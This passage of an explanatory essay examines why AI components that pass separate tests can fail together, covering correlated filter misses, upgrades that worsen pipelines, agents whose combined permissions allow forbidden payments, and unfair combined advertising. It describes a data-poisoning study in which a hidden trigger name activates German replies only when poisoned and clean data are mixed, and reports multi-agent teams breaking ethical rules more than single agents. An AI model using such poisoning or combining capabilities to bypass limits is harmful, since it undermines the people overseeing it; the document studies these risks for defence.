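For two filters that each miss 1%, this comes to 0.01% + ρ × 0.99%. A correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate to about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the rate you get by multiplying, and a correlation of 0.4 raises it to about 0.41%. The better the individual filters are, the more a small correlation matters, because p₁p₂ shrinks much faster than the other term.

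The shop can't measure the correlation from the 300 attacks, since neither filter missed any of them. To show directly that fewer than 0.01% of attacks get past both filters, the shop would need to run about 30,000 attacks without a joint miss, so the second filter has not saved it any testing.

### Do separately built components fail independently?

In the 1980s, some engineers proposed making software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

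The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students had not copied from each other. Four of them independently assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles works as well as comparing the angles themselves, but it can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line at an angle of 180 degrees as well as 0. Each of the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed turned up at both universities. The experiment covered one small program, written mostly by people with little professional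 experience, and the researchers warned against generalising from it. They concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, not that they are useless.

Language models seem to share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve. However, this measure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong.

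In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured joint failures directly, in a setting much like the shop's. The test set included 560 actions by AI agents that a safety check should block, such as deleting a production database. Some of the checks were language models acting as judges, and one was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
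|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules were less accurate than the second language model, but they worked much better in combination with the first one. This suggests that the shop should combine different kinds of checks. However, Yang ran a statistical test but could not establish that rules and models fail independently, and the 1.3% represents only seven actions. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knows the rules can avoid them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of a set of actions from an unfamiliar domain.

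Yang also found a case where testing one component alone would have been misleading. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the added rules caught nothing that any group of three language models had missed, because the models were already catching the same actions.

Buying models from different companies reduces shared failures less than one might hope. Bhardwaj and colleagues had two agents work in turn on each of 18,000 tasks. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models that judged whether statements were true, using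 two methods to read the judgements from the models' internal activity. With one method, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose slightly. This is because about half of the joint error rate in their formula is p₁p₂, the product of the two models' individual error rates. A more accurate second model can therefore reduce joint errors more than one that differs more from the first.

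Adding more models runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts k voters with average correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models, which date from 2024 and 2025, were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Some of the shared errors probably occurred because the "correct" answer for ambiguous sentences was the majority view of 100 people.

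Correlations between pairs can still understate the risk that a large group of models will all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small sample.

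Researchers don't agree on why the errors coincide. Some inputs may be hard for everyone, as some parts of the missile problem were for the students. In Kohli's main experiment, difficulty explained only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall, whereas Yang attributed 32–62% of the excess joint misses to it. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and Yang by how many other checks failed. Inputs that are hard for language models needn't be hard for people. The cause doesn't affect the calculation of two filters' joint miss rate.

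### A guarantee that does add up

Differential privacy is a rare property with a simple and general rule for combining components. It limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Suppose the shop wants to publish statistics about refunds without exposing individual customers. It adds random noise to each figure. The procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two customer databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

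P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

A small ε means that the results would look almost the same whether or not the data included a given customer.

If the shop publishes one statistic with ε₁ and another with ε₂, using fresh noise each time, the two together satisfy differential privacy with ε₁ + ε₂. This is because one customer's data can change the probability of the first result by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and that of the second by at most e^ε₂, so it can change the probability of the pair by at most the product, e^(ε₁+ε₂). If ε₁ is 0.5 and ε₂ is 0.3, the total is 0.8 and the factor is at most about 2.2. The rule still holds if the shop chooses the second statistic after seeing the first.

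This works where multiplying the filters' miss rates failed, for two reasons. The guarantee holds for every possible database, so it needs no assumption about the data that another component could violate. The shop also ensures that the noise is independent by drawing it anew for each release, whereas it can only hope for or measure independence between two filters. The guarantee comes from a proof about the procedure rather than from test results, but a tester should still check that the code adds the noise correctly.

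The guarantee also gets weaker with every release. Twelve monthly statistics at ε = 0.5 add up to 6, which allows a factor of about 400 and gives customers very little protection. More advanced rules give lower totals for long series of releases, but none of them eliminates the privacy loss. The shop can calculate the total in advance and stop publishing before it gets too high. It can't do the same for fairness, because components that each pass a fairness test can form a system that fails.

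## Can improving one component make the whole system worse?

Improving a component can make a system worse if the other components relied on how the old one behaved, including its mistakes. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied this in a photo-captioning program with three learned components. A visual detector lists words that might apply to the photo, each with a score. A language model then uses those words to write the 500 most likely captions. It is a simple statistical model, not an LLM, and it never receives the photo. A reranker then compares the captions with the photo and picks the best match.

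For one photo, the program wrote "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. Kästner and colleagues explain that all three components contributed to the mistake. The detector listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model put the word in an odd sentence, which ranked 108th of its 500 sentences, and the reranker chose that sentence anyway. A developer with time to improve only one component couldn't tell from this caption which one to work on.

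Another photo showed a teddy bear, a pair of glasses and a keyboard. The detector also listed "computer", which was wrong, and the caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The researchers corrected the list by removing "computer" and giving the remaining words full scores. The new caption was worse. It described a person wearing the glasses and holding the bear, but there was no person in the photo. The language model assigns a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses, so when "glasses" got a higher score, the model generated a caption with a person wearing them. Nushi and colleagues call this a non-monotonic error, meaning that better output from a component doesn't always lead to better output from the system.

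Fixing a bug in ordinary software can also make the result worse if the bug was canceling out another one. The specification then helps the developer find the second bug, but the caption program's language model has no specification.

To find out how much each component mattered, Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct the components' outputs for 1,000 photos. They fed the corrections back into the running program, which let them test an improved component without building it. Other workers rated the captions from 1 to 5, and 4 or 5 counted as satisfactory.

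| Component corrected by hand | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The reranker was the best component to improve, although the program's designers had expected it to be the detector. On average, the interactions were small, since the three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points and correcting everything together gained 29.1.

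Correcting only the activities in the detector's word lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions to 57.1%. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1%, but correcting both gave 68.0%. The drops from correcting activities, alone or in addition to objects, amount to 7 and 11 photos out of 1,000, so they could be noise in the ratings. The researchers did find a plausible cause, though. Even when given the right activity, the language model sometimes wrote nonsensical captions such as "A woman holding an office".

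### Self-defeating improvements

Nobody retrained the caption model after the detector's word lists improved. Retraining might have taught it to use the better lists, but *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that retraining does not always solve the problem.

They describe a system as a directed graph, in which each vertex is a model and an edge from v to w means that w receives v's output. Each model has a test loss ℓ, a measure of its errors on a fixed set of test cases. A developer replaces v with v′ and then retrains w on the new inputs, which produces w′. The change is a self-defeating improvement if

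ℓ(v′) < ℓ(v) but ℓ(w′) > ℓ(w)

To see how this can happen, consider four losses on the downstream task:

- L* is the lowest loss that any model could achieve from the original data.
- Lᵥ is the lowest loss that any model could achieve using v's output.
- Lₕ is the lowest loss that the chosen type of downstream model could achieve using v's output.
- L is the loss of the downstream model that the developer actually trained.

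The gap between the actual loss and the best possible one then splits into three parts:

L − L* = (Lᵥ − L*) + (Lₕ − Lᵥ) + (L − Lₕ)

The first part, the upstream error, rises when the new upstream model discards information the downstream model needs. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs the same way. A second model that identifies dog breeds from those representations would then get worse, and retraining it couldn't restore the missing information.

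The second part, the approximation error, comes from the limits of the type of model used downstream. If the model can only separate two groups of points with a straight line, more accurate points may be harder for it to separate. The third part, the estimation error, comes from limited training data. The downstream model may be able to use the improved input in principle but need more examples to learn how.

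Suppose, for instance, that the four losses are 2%, 5%, 6% and 8%, so the three errors are 3, 1 and 2 points. After an upstream improvement, the losses are 2%, 4%, 5% and 10%, and the errors are 2, 1 and 5 points. The upstream model now passes on more useful information, but the downstream model has too few examples to exploit it, and its loss rises from 8% to 10%.

A system with two upstream models can also have a compatibility error, where one upstream model is not the best match for the other. For example, the shop might use one model to read customers' damage claims, another to examine their photos, and a third to combine the two verdicts. Of 100 claims, 50 are valid. Both upstream models accept all the valid claims, but the text model also accepts 20 invalid ones and the photo model accepts 10 different invalid ones. The third model learns to approve a claim only if both accept it, and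 gets all 100 right.

The shop then buys a better text model, which wrongly accepts only 10 claims, but the photo model wrongly accepts the same 10. The two models now agree on every claim, so the third model can't distinguish those 10 from the 50 valid ones.

| | Old text model | New text model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the text model | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the photo model | 90% | 90% |
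| Best possible accuracy of the third model | 100% | 90% |

No amount of retraining can raise the last figure. The text model's mistakes were more numerous before, but they were in different places.

Wu and colleagues also produced self-defeating improvements in a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model compares images from two cameras and estimates each object's disparity, which is how far it shifts between the two images. Nearby objects shift more, so ordinary code can turn the estimates into a three-dimensional map. Two more models use the map to detect cars and pedestrians.

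The researchers improved the disparity model by changing what it was trained to minimise, which cut its test loss from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors, using two designs for each. The scores below are average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.

| Detector | Old disparity model | Improved disparity model | Perfect disparity |
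|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Three of the four scores fell. When the researchers scored the same detectors on a view from above, all four scores fell. The drops for cars are only about one point, and another training run might change them. Perfect disparity estimates would have helped every detector a great deal, so the detectors could benefit from better input, though not from this improvement.

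The car detectors probably suffered from upstream error, because the new disparity model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate further away, where most of the cars were. That can't explain the pedestrian results, because the detectors were tested only on pedestrians within 20 metres. But they were also trained on more distant pedestrians, and the noisier data on those seem to have made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the improved disparity model gave better results with both designs. Point-RCNN's score rose from 30.5 to 34.2, close to its original 34.4.

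Wu and colleagues attribute such effects to entanglement between models, and quote the phrase "changing anything changes everything" from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015). The phrase exaggerates the average result, since the gains in the captioning program nearly added up, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that upstream improvements often help downstream models. It is more useful as advice about what to retest, because a developer can't safely assume that any downstream component is unaffected.

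### Upgrades in language-model pipelines

Language models accept almost any text, so they might cope better with a changed input than a pedestrian detector does. Large upgrades to one component often do improve the whole system. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 830 difficult research questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The models first searched with BM25, a traditional keyword-matching retriever, and then with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares vectors as the shop's retriever does. The change made all ten models more accurate. GPT-5 rose from 55.9% to 70.1%, and GPT-4.1 from 14.6% to 35.4%. The researchers tried two models with five retrievers, and for both, ranking the retrievers by the model's final accuracy gave the same order as ranking them by their own scores.

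Other component upgrades have also improved the whole system. *AgentIR* (2026) trained a retriever to use the agent's reasoning as well as its search query, which raised one research agent's accuracy by 17.6 percentage points. The paper reports that the retriever also worked well with two other agents. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), using a stronger model to combine several agents' work generally improved the final answers.

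Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, used an automatic tool to rewrite the prompts in pipelines that ran on GPT-4o. Accuracy rose by 1 to 27 percentage points on four of six tasks and stayed at zero on the other two. No task got worse results, perhaps because the tool adjusts all the prompts in a pipeline rather than just one.

Which retriever works better can depend on how the documents are divided. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used the same 830 questions but split the documents into passages of at most 250 words. With these passages, the model gpt-oss-20b reached 57.2% accuracy using BM25 and 41.7% using Qwen3-Embedding-8B. On whole documents, it had scored 25.9% with BM25 and 42.1% with Qwen.

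There were two reasons. First, BM25's default settings handled long documents badly, so the earlier comparison partly measured a poor configuration. With settings meant for documents, BM25 reached 44.3%, slightly ahead of Qwen. Second, the agents wrote short searches full of keywords and quotation marks, which suit BM25. When Chen, Ma and colleagues tested the retrievers alone, they used the complete questions as queries, and BM25 found only 1.2% of the relevant documents in its top five results. That was a valid test of the component, but it used queries unlike those an agent sends.

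### How often do upgrades backfire?

Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, tested 15 combinations of a retriever and a reranker, a model that reorders the passages the retriever finds, in pipelines that write reports. They scored each combination on how many of the required facts its top documents covered, and each report on how many of those facts it contained with a correct citation. The two scores were positively correlated. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.81 in the simplest pipeline but 0.29 in a pipeline that checks its results for gaps and searches again.

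A positive correlation doesn't mean that each upgrade helps. The published scores include 62 cases in which adding a reranker improved the retrieval score, and the reports got worse in just over half of them:

| Retriever before the upgrade | Reports improved | Reports got worse | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, the weakest | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Four stronger retrievers | 16 | 30 | 2 |

Many of the changes are small enough to be noise, although one pipeline's coverage of the required facts fell from 51% to 26%. All of these pipelines used the same language model, so the table doesn't give a general rate of reversals. It suggests that replacing a weak component is fairly safe, while improving an already strong one may be about as likely to hurt the system as to help it. These odds also depend on the task. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, reranking consistently made the agents more accurate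 and raised the best score from 57.2% to 68.9%.

Rerankers can cause harm even when they improve retrieval. According to *The Distracting Effect* (2025), reranking brings more relevant passages to the top, but the irrelevant ones that remain there are more likely to mislead the model. For a question about one of the shop's kettles, a weak retriever might return a page about coffee machines, which the model would probably ignore. A better retriever might return the care sheet for a different kettle, which is more likely to mislead it. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) also found, on 2,724 questions, that relevance scores did not reliably predict answer quality. That experiment changed only the choice and order of passages, so differences in the model or its prompt can't explain the result.

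Whether a system has become worse can also depend on what is measured. Samuel and colleagues added a reranker to five systems that write articles from videos. In four of them, the articles became more accurate but left out more of the required information.

### Stronger models in the wrong place

A stronger language model can do badly in a system designed around a weaker one. When Meng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with the Qwen retriever on whole documents, it answered 45.1% of the questions correctly. The older GPT-5 had scored 70.1% with the same retriever and documents in Chen, Ma and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.2 searched about 74 times per question, compared with 22 for GPT-5, and on 354 of the 830 questions it reached the limit of 100 steps, which counted as a failure. It was right on about 79% of the questions it finished. Those were probably the easier ones, and the two teams ran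 their experiments separately, but the limit clearly lowered the newer model's score a lot.

The harness, the code that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools, can change which model performs best. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) paired five models with four harnesses and found that the ranking of the models changed from one harness to another. Models did not reliably perform best in their own developer's harness. The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agreed on the ranking of the same models, and found scores from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, with higher scores meaning closer agreement.

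A worthwhile upgrade can also show no benefit at first. Chen, Davis and colleagues built a pipeline in which one model finds a task in a long table and another solves it. A typical task is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11), where a true comparison counts as 1, so the answer is 49. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right task but got the comparison wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved every task it was given but often picked the wrong one.

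| Finds the task | Solves the task | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% |

Suppose a developer starts with GPT-4o mini as both components and replaces only the first with Claude. The first component is now perfect, but the final score doesn't improve, because the second component, still GPT-4o mini, can't solve the tasks. A developer who keeps only changes that raise the end-to-end score would undo the upgrade and never reach 100%. A component test would have shown that the upgrade was worth keeping.

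A weaker component may occasionally help. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), several models answer a question and a judge picks the best answer. A team that included a weaker model did better than a team of strong ones, possibly because the contrast made the best answer easier to recognise. The paper describes this result as exploratory, and designing a system around it now would be unwise.

### Better on average, worse for some customers

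Even an upgrade that improves the whole system usually introduces some new failures. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) examined nine combinations of a model update and a benchmark. In all nine, the new model reliably failed on some questions that the old one had got right, while reliably answering others that the old one had got wrong.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 saved customer requests and its assistant handles 800 of them correctly. A new model fixes 100 of the failures but mishandles 54 requests that used to work. The score rises from 80% to 84.6%, but those 54 customers get worse service. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports a loss at about this rate in a program that judges search results. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, it got 6.7% of the previously correct judgements wrong. Going back to Llama 3 would not have solved the problem, because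 it would have lost 21.8% of Llama 3.1's correct judgements.

Some of the new failures may be trivial to a person but serious for the next component. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, one update lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 3.9 percentage points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under more lenient marking. An extra sentence before the answer may not bother a customer, but it might cause the shop's refund tool to reject a request.

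The shop should therefore compare the old and new assistants request by request, and run each request several times, because a model's answer to the same request can vary by chance. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* cites measurements in which running each item once missed 42% of the items whose results had reliably changed.

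## Can components that are each safe or fair form a system that is not?

The captioning program and the car detectors still did the same job, but less accurately. Components can also combine to do something that none of them can do alone. If that new ability is harmful, a tester who checks each component separately will miss it.

Suppose the shop uses two AI agents. One can change the bank account that a customer's refunds go to, but can't pay anyone. The other can pay refunds, but only into the account on file. Neither can send the shop's money to a stranger on its own, but together they can, if the first puts the stranger's account on file and the second pays a refund into it.

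### Two safe agents, one forbidden result

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this pattern into a theorem. Let u₁ be the ability to change the account, u₂ the ability to pay a refund, and f the forbidden result, paying a stranger. There is one rule:

{u₁, u₂} → f

The rule applies only when both abilities are present. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything that someone who starts with that set can reach. To calculate it, take the set, apply every rule whose conditions it meets, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. Here,

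cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

An agent counts as safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. By this definition, each of the two agents is safe but the pair is not, which proves that safe components can form an unsafe system.

Spera represents this rule with a hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several points at once. An ordinary diagram of points and arrows can't represent it, because an arrow from u to v means that having u is enough to get v. An arrow from u₁ to f would mean that the accounts agent can pay strangers by itself, which is false. With no arrow to f, the diagram would show that nobody can. Every path to f in an ordinary diagram starts from a single capability, so if two agents can reach f together, one of them could already reach it alone. Adding a point for "has both u₁ and u₂" doesn't help, because reaching that point would require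 the same two-part rule.

Spera concedes that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that the mathematics behind it is old. Security engineers have known for decades that an attacker can combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. One simple counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, but it can't show how often the problem occurs. Spera also examined 900 runs by agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such steps are therefore common in these benchmarks, but they can be entirely harmless, as when a travel agent has to search both flights and hotels to find the best combined price, so the figure doesn't show how often dangerous combinations occur.

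Spera also claims, too strongly, that better component design cannot repair the failure. If the refunds agent could pay only the card used for the purchase, changing the account on file would achieve nothing and the two agents would be safe together. The shop could write that restriction into the agent's contract, but it might not realise the restriction mattered while looking at the refunds agent alone.

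### Checking the combined set

The natural remedy is to calculate the closure for all the agents' capabilities together. The work grows in proportion to the number and size of the rules, so a computer can handle thousands of them almost instantly. The shop would repeat the calculation whenever it added an agent or a tool.

Spera, who cites a provisional patent on the method, also suggests listing the minimal unsafe sets in advance. These are sets of capabilities that are unsafe together but become safe if any one is removed. Checking whether a set of ten capabilities belongs on the list takes eleven closure calculations, one for the whole set and one with each capability left out. Spera's claim that this check is coNP-complete, which would make it impractical for large sets, therefore appears to be mistaken. The complete list can still be enormous. If a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients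 and two different tools can supply each one, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets. But the shop can check the agents it has without the list.

A much bigger obstacle is that the shop has to write down the rules. If it hasn't recorded that changing an account and paying a refund together make it possible to pay a stranger, the calculation won't reveal that the two agents can do this. Writing such rules is feasible for tools and permissions, which are few and have definite effects, but much harder for a language model, whose abilities nobody can list completely. The relevant components may also include models outside the shop's own product. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe, so testing models one at a time is inadequate.

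### Two fair advertisers

Differential privacy adds up across components in a predictable way, but fairness does not. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, mostly use a definition called individual fairness, which requires a program to treat similar people similarly. If pᵤ and pᵥ are the probabilities that two people u and v get a favourable result, then

|pᵤ − pᵥ| ≤ D(u, v)

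where D(u, v) measures, from 0 to 1, how much the two people differ in ways that matter for the task. Two equally qualified applicants have D = 0 for a job, so they must have the same chance.

Suppose a kettle shop and an employer both want the only advert space on a website. Ruth and Omar are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each of them with probability 50%. Ruth has just moved house and is much more likely to need a kettle, so the shop bids for her with probability 80% and for Omar with probability 20%. Each advertiser is fair by its own measure. When both bid, the shop wins because it pays more.

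A visitor sees the job advert only if the employer bids and the shop doesn't. If the shop bids with probability p and the employer with probability p′, the chance is (1 − p) × p′.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Shop bids | 80% | 20% |
| Employer bids | 50% | 50% |
| Visitor sees the job advert | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% |

Omar is four times as likely as Ruth to hear about a job for which they are equally qualified. The employer could not discover this by testing only its own program. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any rule the website uses to choose between bidders, there are fair advertisers whose combined results are unfair, so changing the rule does not solve the problem in general. They also cite Lambrecht and Tucker's research on real adverts that were meant to be gender-neutral but reached people unevenly because demand for some groups' attention was higher.

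A simple fix is for the website to pick one advertiser at random and let only that one decide whether to bid. If both are equally likely to be picked, Ruth and Omar each see the job advert with probability 0.5 × 50% = 25%. Neither advertiser has to change its program or know about the other. But the chosen advertiser may decide not to bid, so the share of visits with no advert rises, in this example from 25% to 50%.

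Testing the combined result can still miss the unfairness, because the tester has to choose which groups to compare. Suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, and 50 of the women are new mothers. The employer's advert reaches 50 of the men. The shop always outbids the employer for new mothers. When the employer finds that it is reaching too few women, it raises its bids for them until its advert reaches all 50 women who are not new mothers. The advert now reaches 50% of each sex, so it passes a test by gender, although no new mother has seen it. Dwork and Ilvento add that an employer may not be allowed to collect data on who has children, and without that data it can't test for this problem.

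Group measures can also give false alarms. In an example from the paper, half of group A has a 50% chance of success and the other half is certain to succeed, while everyone in group B has a 75% chance, so both groups average 75%. If everyone gets two tries and needs only one success, group A averages 87.5% and group B 93.75%. The averages now differ, even though any two people's chances are at least as close as before. Dwork and Ilvento regard this failure as a technicality.

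A system can also be fair when its components are unfair. If one interviewer has a 60% chance of choosing Ruth over Omar and another has a 60% chance of choosing Omar over Ruth, assigning one of them at random gives each candidate a 50% chance. Component tests can therefore lead us to reject a fair system as well as accept an unfair one.

### Clean data that brings out a hidden effect

A dataset is a component too. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples that may come from several suppliers. A careful buyer might train a separate test model on each supplier's data and reject any dataset that causes bad behaviour.

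*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed how that check can fail. The researchers instructed a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers in requests that all mentioned the name Michael. The resulting examples, which they called poisoned, contained no German words. The same model, without the German instruction, produced clean examples for requests with other names or no name.

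A fresh copy of the model, trained only on 5,000 poisoned examples, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples to the training data, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Neither kind of data produced this behaviour alone, much as neither of the shop's agents could pay a stranger alone.

The team found the same pattern with a less harmless behaviour and with a different kind of program:

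| What the researchers measured when the trigger was present | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Misaligned answers after training on examples of cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits that an image classifier misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the second experiment, the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, so the poisoned data alone seemed almost harmless.

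More training doesn't explain the German result. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many examples produced at most 4.0% German. Adding general instructions instead of clean number lists also had no effect, so the clean data had to resemble the poisoned data.

In the poisoned data, number lists and the name Michael always appear together, and Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model tends to link German with the lists. Ordinary questions contain no such lists, so the link stays hidden. In their explanation, the clean lists break this link and leave Michael as the only remaining clue. Similarly, someone who falls ill every time she eats fish with lemon sauce may blame the fish, but if she then eats fish without the sauce many times and stays well, she will blame the sauce.

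A supplier could therefore test its data honestly, find nothing, and sell it to a customer whose own harmless data completes the effect. The customer needs to test the model trained on the combined data. Even this test might miss the problem, because the model behaved normally whenever the name was absent. An end-to-end test of a shop's assistant, for example, would miss it unless one of the fictitious customers was named Michael.

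It isn't clear how common this is outside the laboratory. The researchers built the poisoned data themselves, and their language models were small. Earlier studies had mostly found that clean data weakened a poison, made no difference to it, or confined its effect to the trigger. Another small model learned to answer in German from poisoned examples alone, when there were enough of them. A buyer could have caught that by testing the dataset separately, but again only with questions that mentioned Michael.

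### Joining protocols

Agents from different companies communicate through protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging requests. For example, the Model Context Protocol governs how a model calls tools, and Agent-to-Agent governs how one agent hands a task to another. A product may use both, with code that connects them.

Suppose one protocol requires a customer's consent before any payment, and another has no consent step. If a bridge between them can send a payment request by either route, a payment can go through without consent even though both protocols work as written. Zheng and Zhang (2026) describe this pattern, among others, in *AgentRFC*. They built formal models of five ways of joining protocols and used a program to search the possible sequences of events for violations of 21 security properties. The program found violations of 20. According to the paper, none of these violations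 could have been detected by analysing each protocol separately.

The parts were not all secure to begin with, so this result doesn't show that joining two secure protocols almost always makes an insecure system. The same researchers had checked five protocols separately against 11 security principles and found 33 violations in the 55 combinations of protocol and principle. Some of their joined models start from a weakness of this kind and trace how it spreads. The models were also small, with two or three agents each. A violation in a small model is evidence that something can go wrong, but it doesn't show how likely that is. Zheng and Zhang have held back the full results until the disclosure process ends.

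The finding about the bridges is probably more useful to an integrator. None of the protocols sets security requirements for the bridge, and it can take actions that neither protocol records. The integrator often writes the bridge code, so no supplier's test will cover it.

### Groups of agents

Agents that work together also influence each other. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. Some teams acted as a consultancy proposing business solutions, and others as a software company building products. The teams achieved the business goals better than single agents did, but followed their ethical rules less well. The transcripts suggested that this happened because agents given a narrow piece of the task lost sight of ethical limits that applied to the whole, and because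 well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

The shop could easily make the first mistake. If one agent decides which customers to contact and another writes the messages, the second agent may have no record that the customers on its list had asked not to receive advertising.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites this and similar experiments as evidence that alignment doesn't carry over from individuals to groups, but notes that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The experiments show that groups can behave worse than their members do alone. This is a weaker claim than Spera's theorem, but it still makes a single agent's score a poor predictor of the team's.

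Discussion among copies of the same model can change their moral judgments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable it is to harm one person for the benefit of others. Each model judged the dilemmas alone and then in a group of two or three copies of itself. The groups were more accepting of direct harm, such as pushing one person to save five. Their odds of giving a rating above any given level were about 1.8 times as high (an effect of 0.594 in log-odds). Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, did not change significantly, and GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three. Philosophers disagree about whether the groups' answers are worse, and human groups shift in the same direction. But a hospital that approved a model based on its individual answers would get different judgments if it used the model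 in groups.

In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) studied tasks closer to commercial use. Ten agents proposed stock portfolios and revised them over several rounds after reading each other's choices. When the models' randomness setting was low, a modest initial preference for American companies grew into a biased consensus within one or two rounds, and the portfolios earned less. Increasing randomness or mixing different kinds of agents made the groups more resistant to this bias. Developers often choose low randomness to make a product predictable, which helps with a single agent but may do harm when ten agents influence each other.

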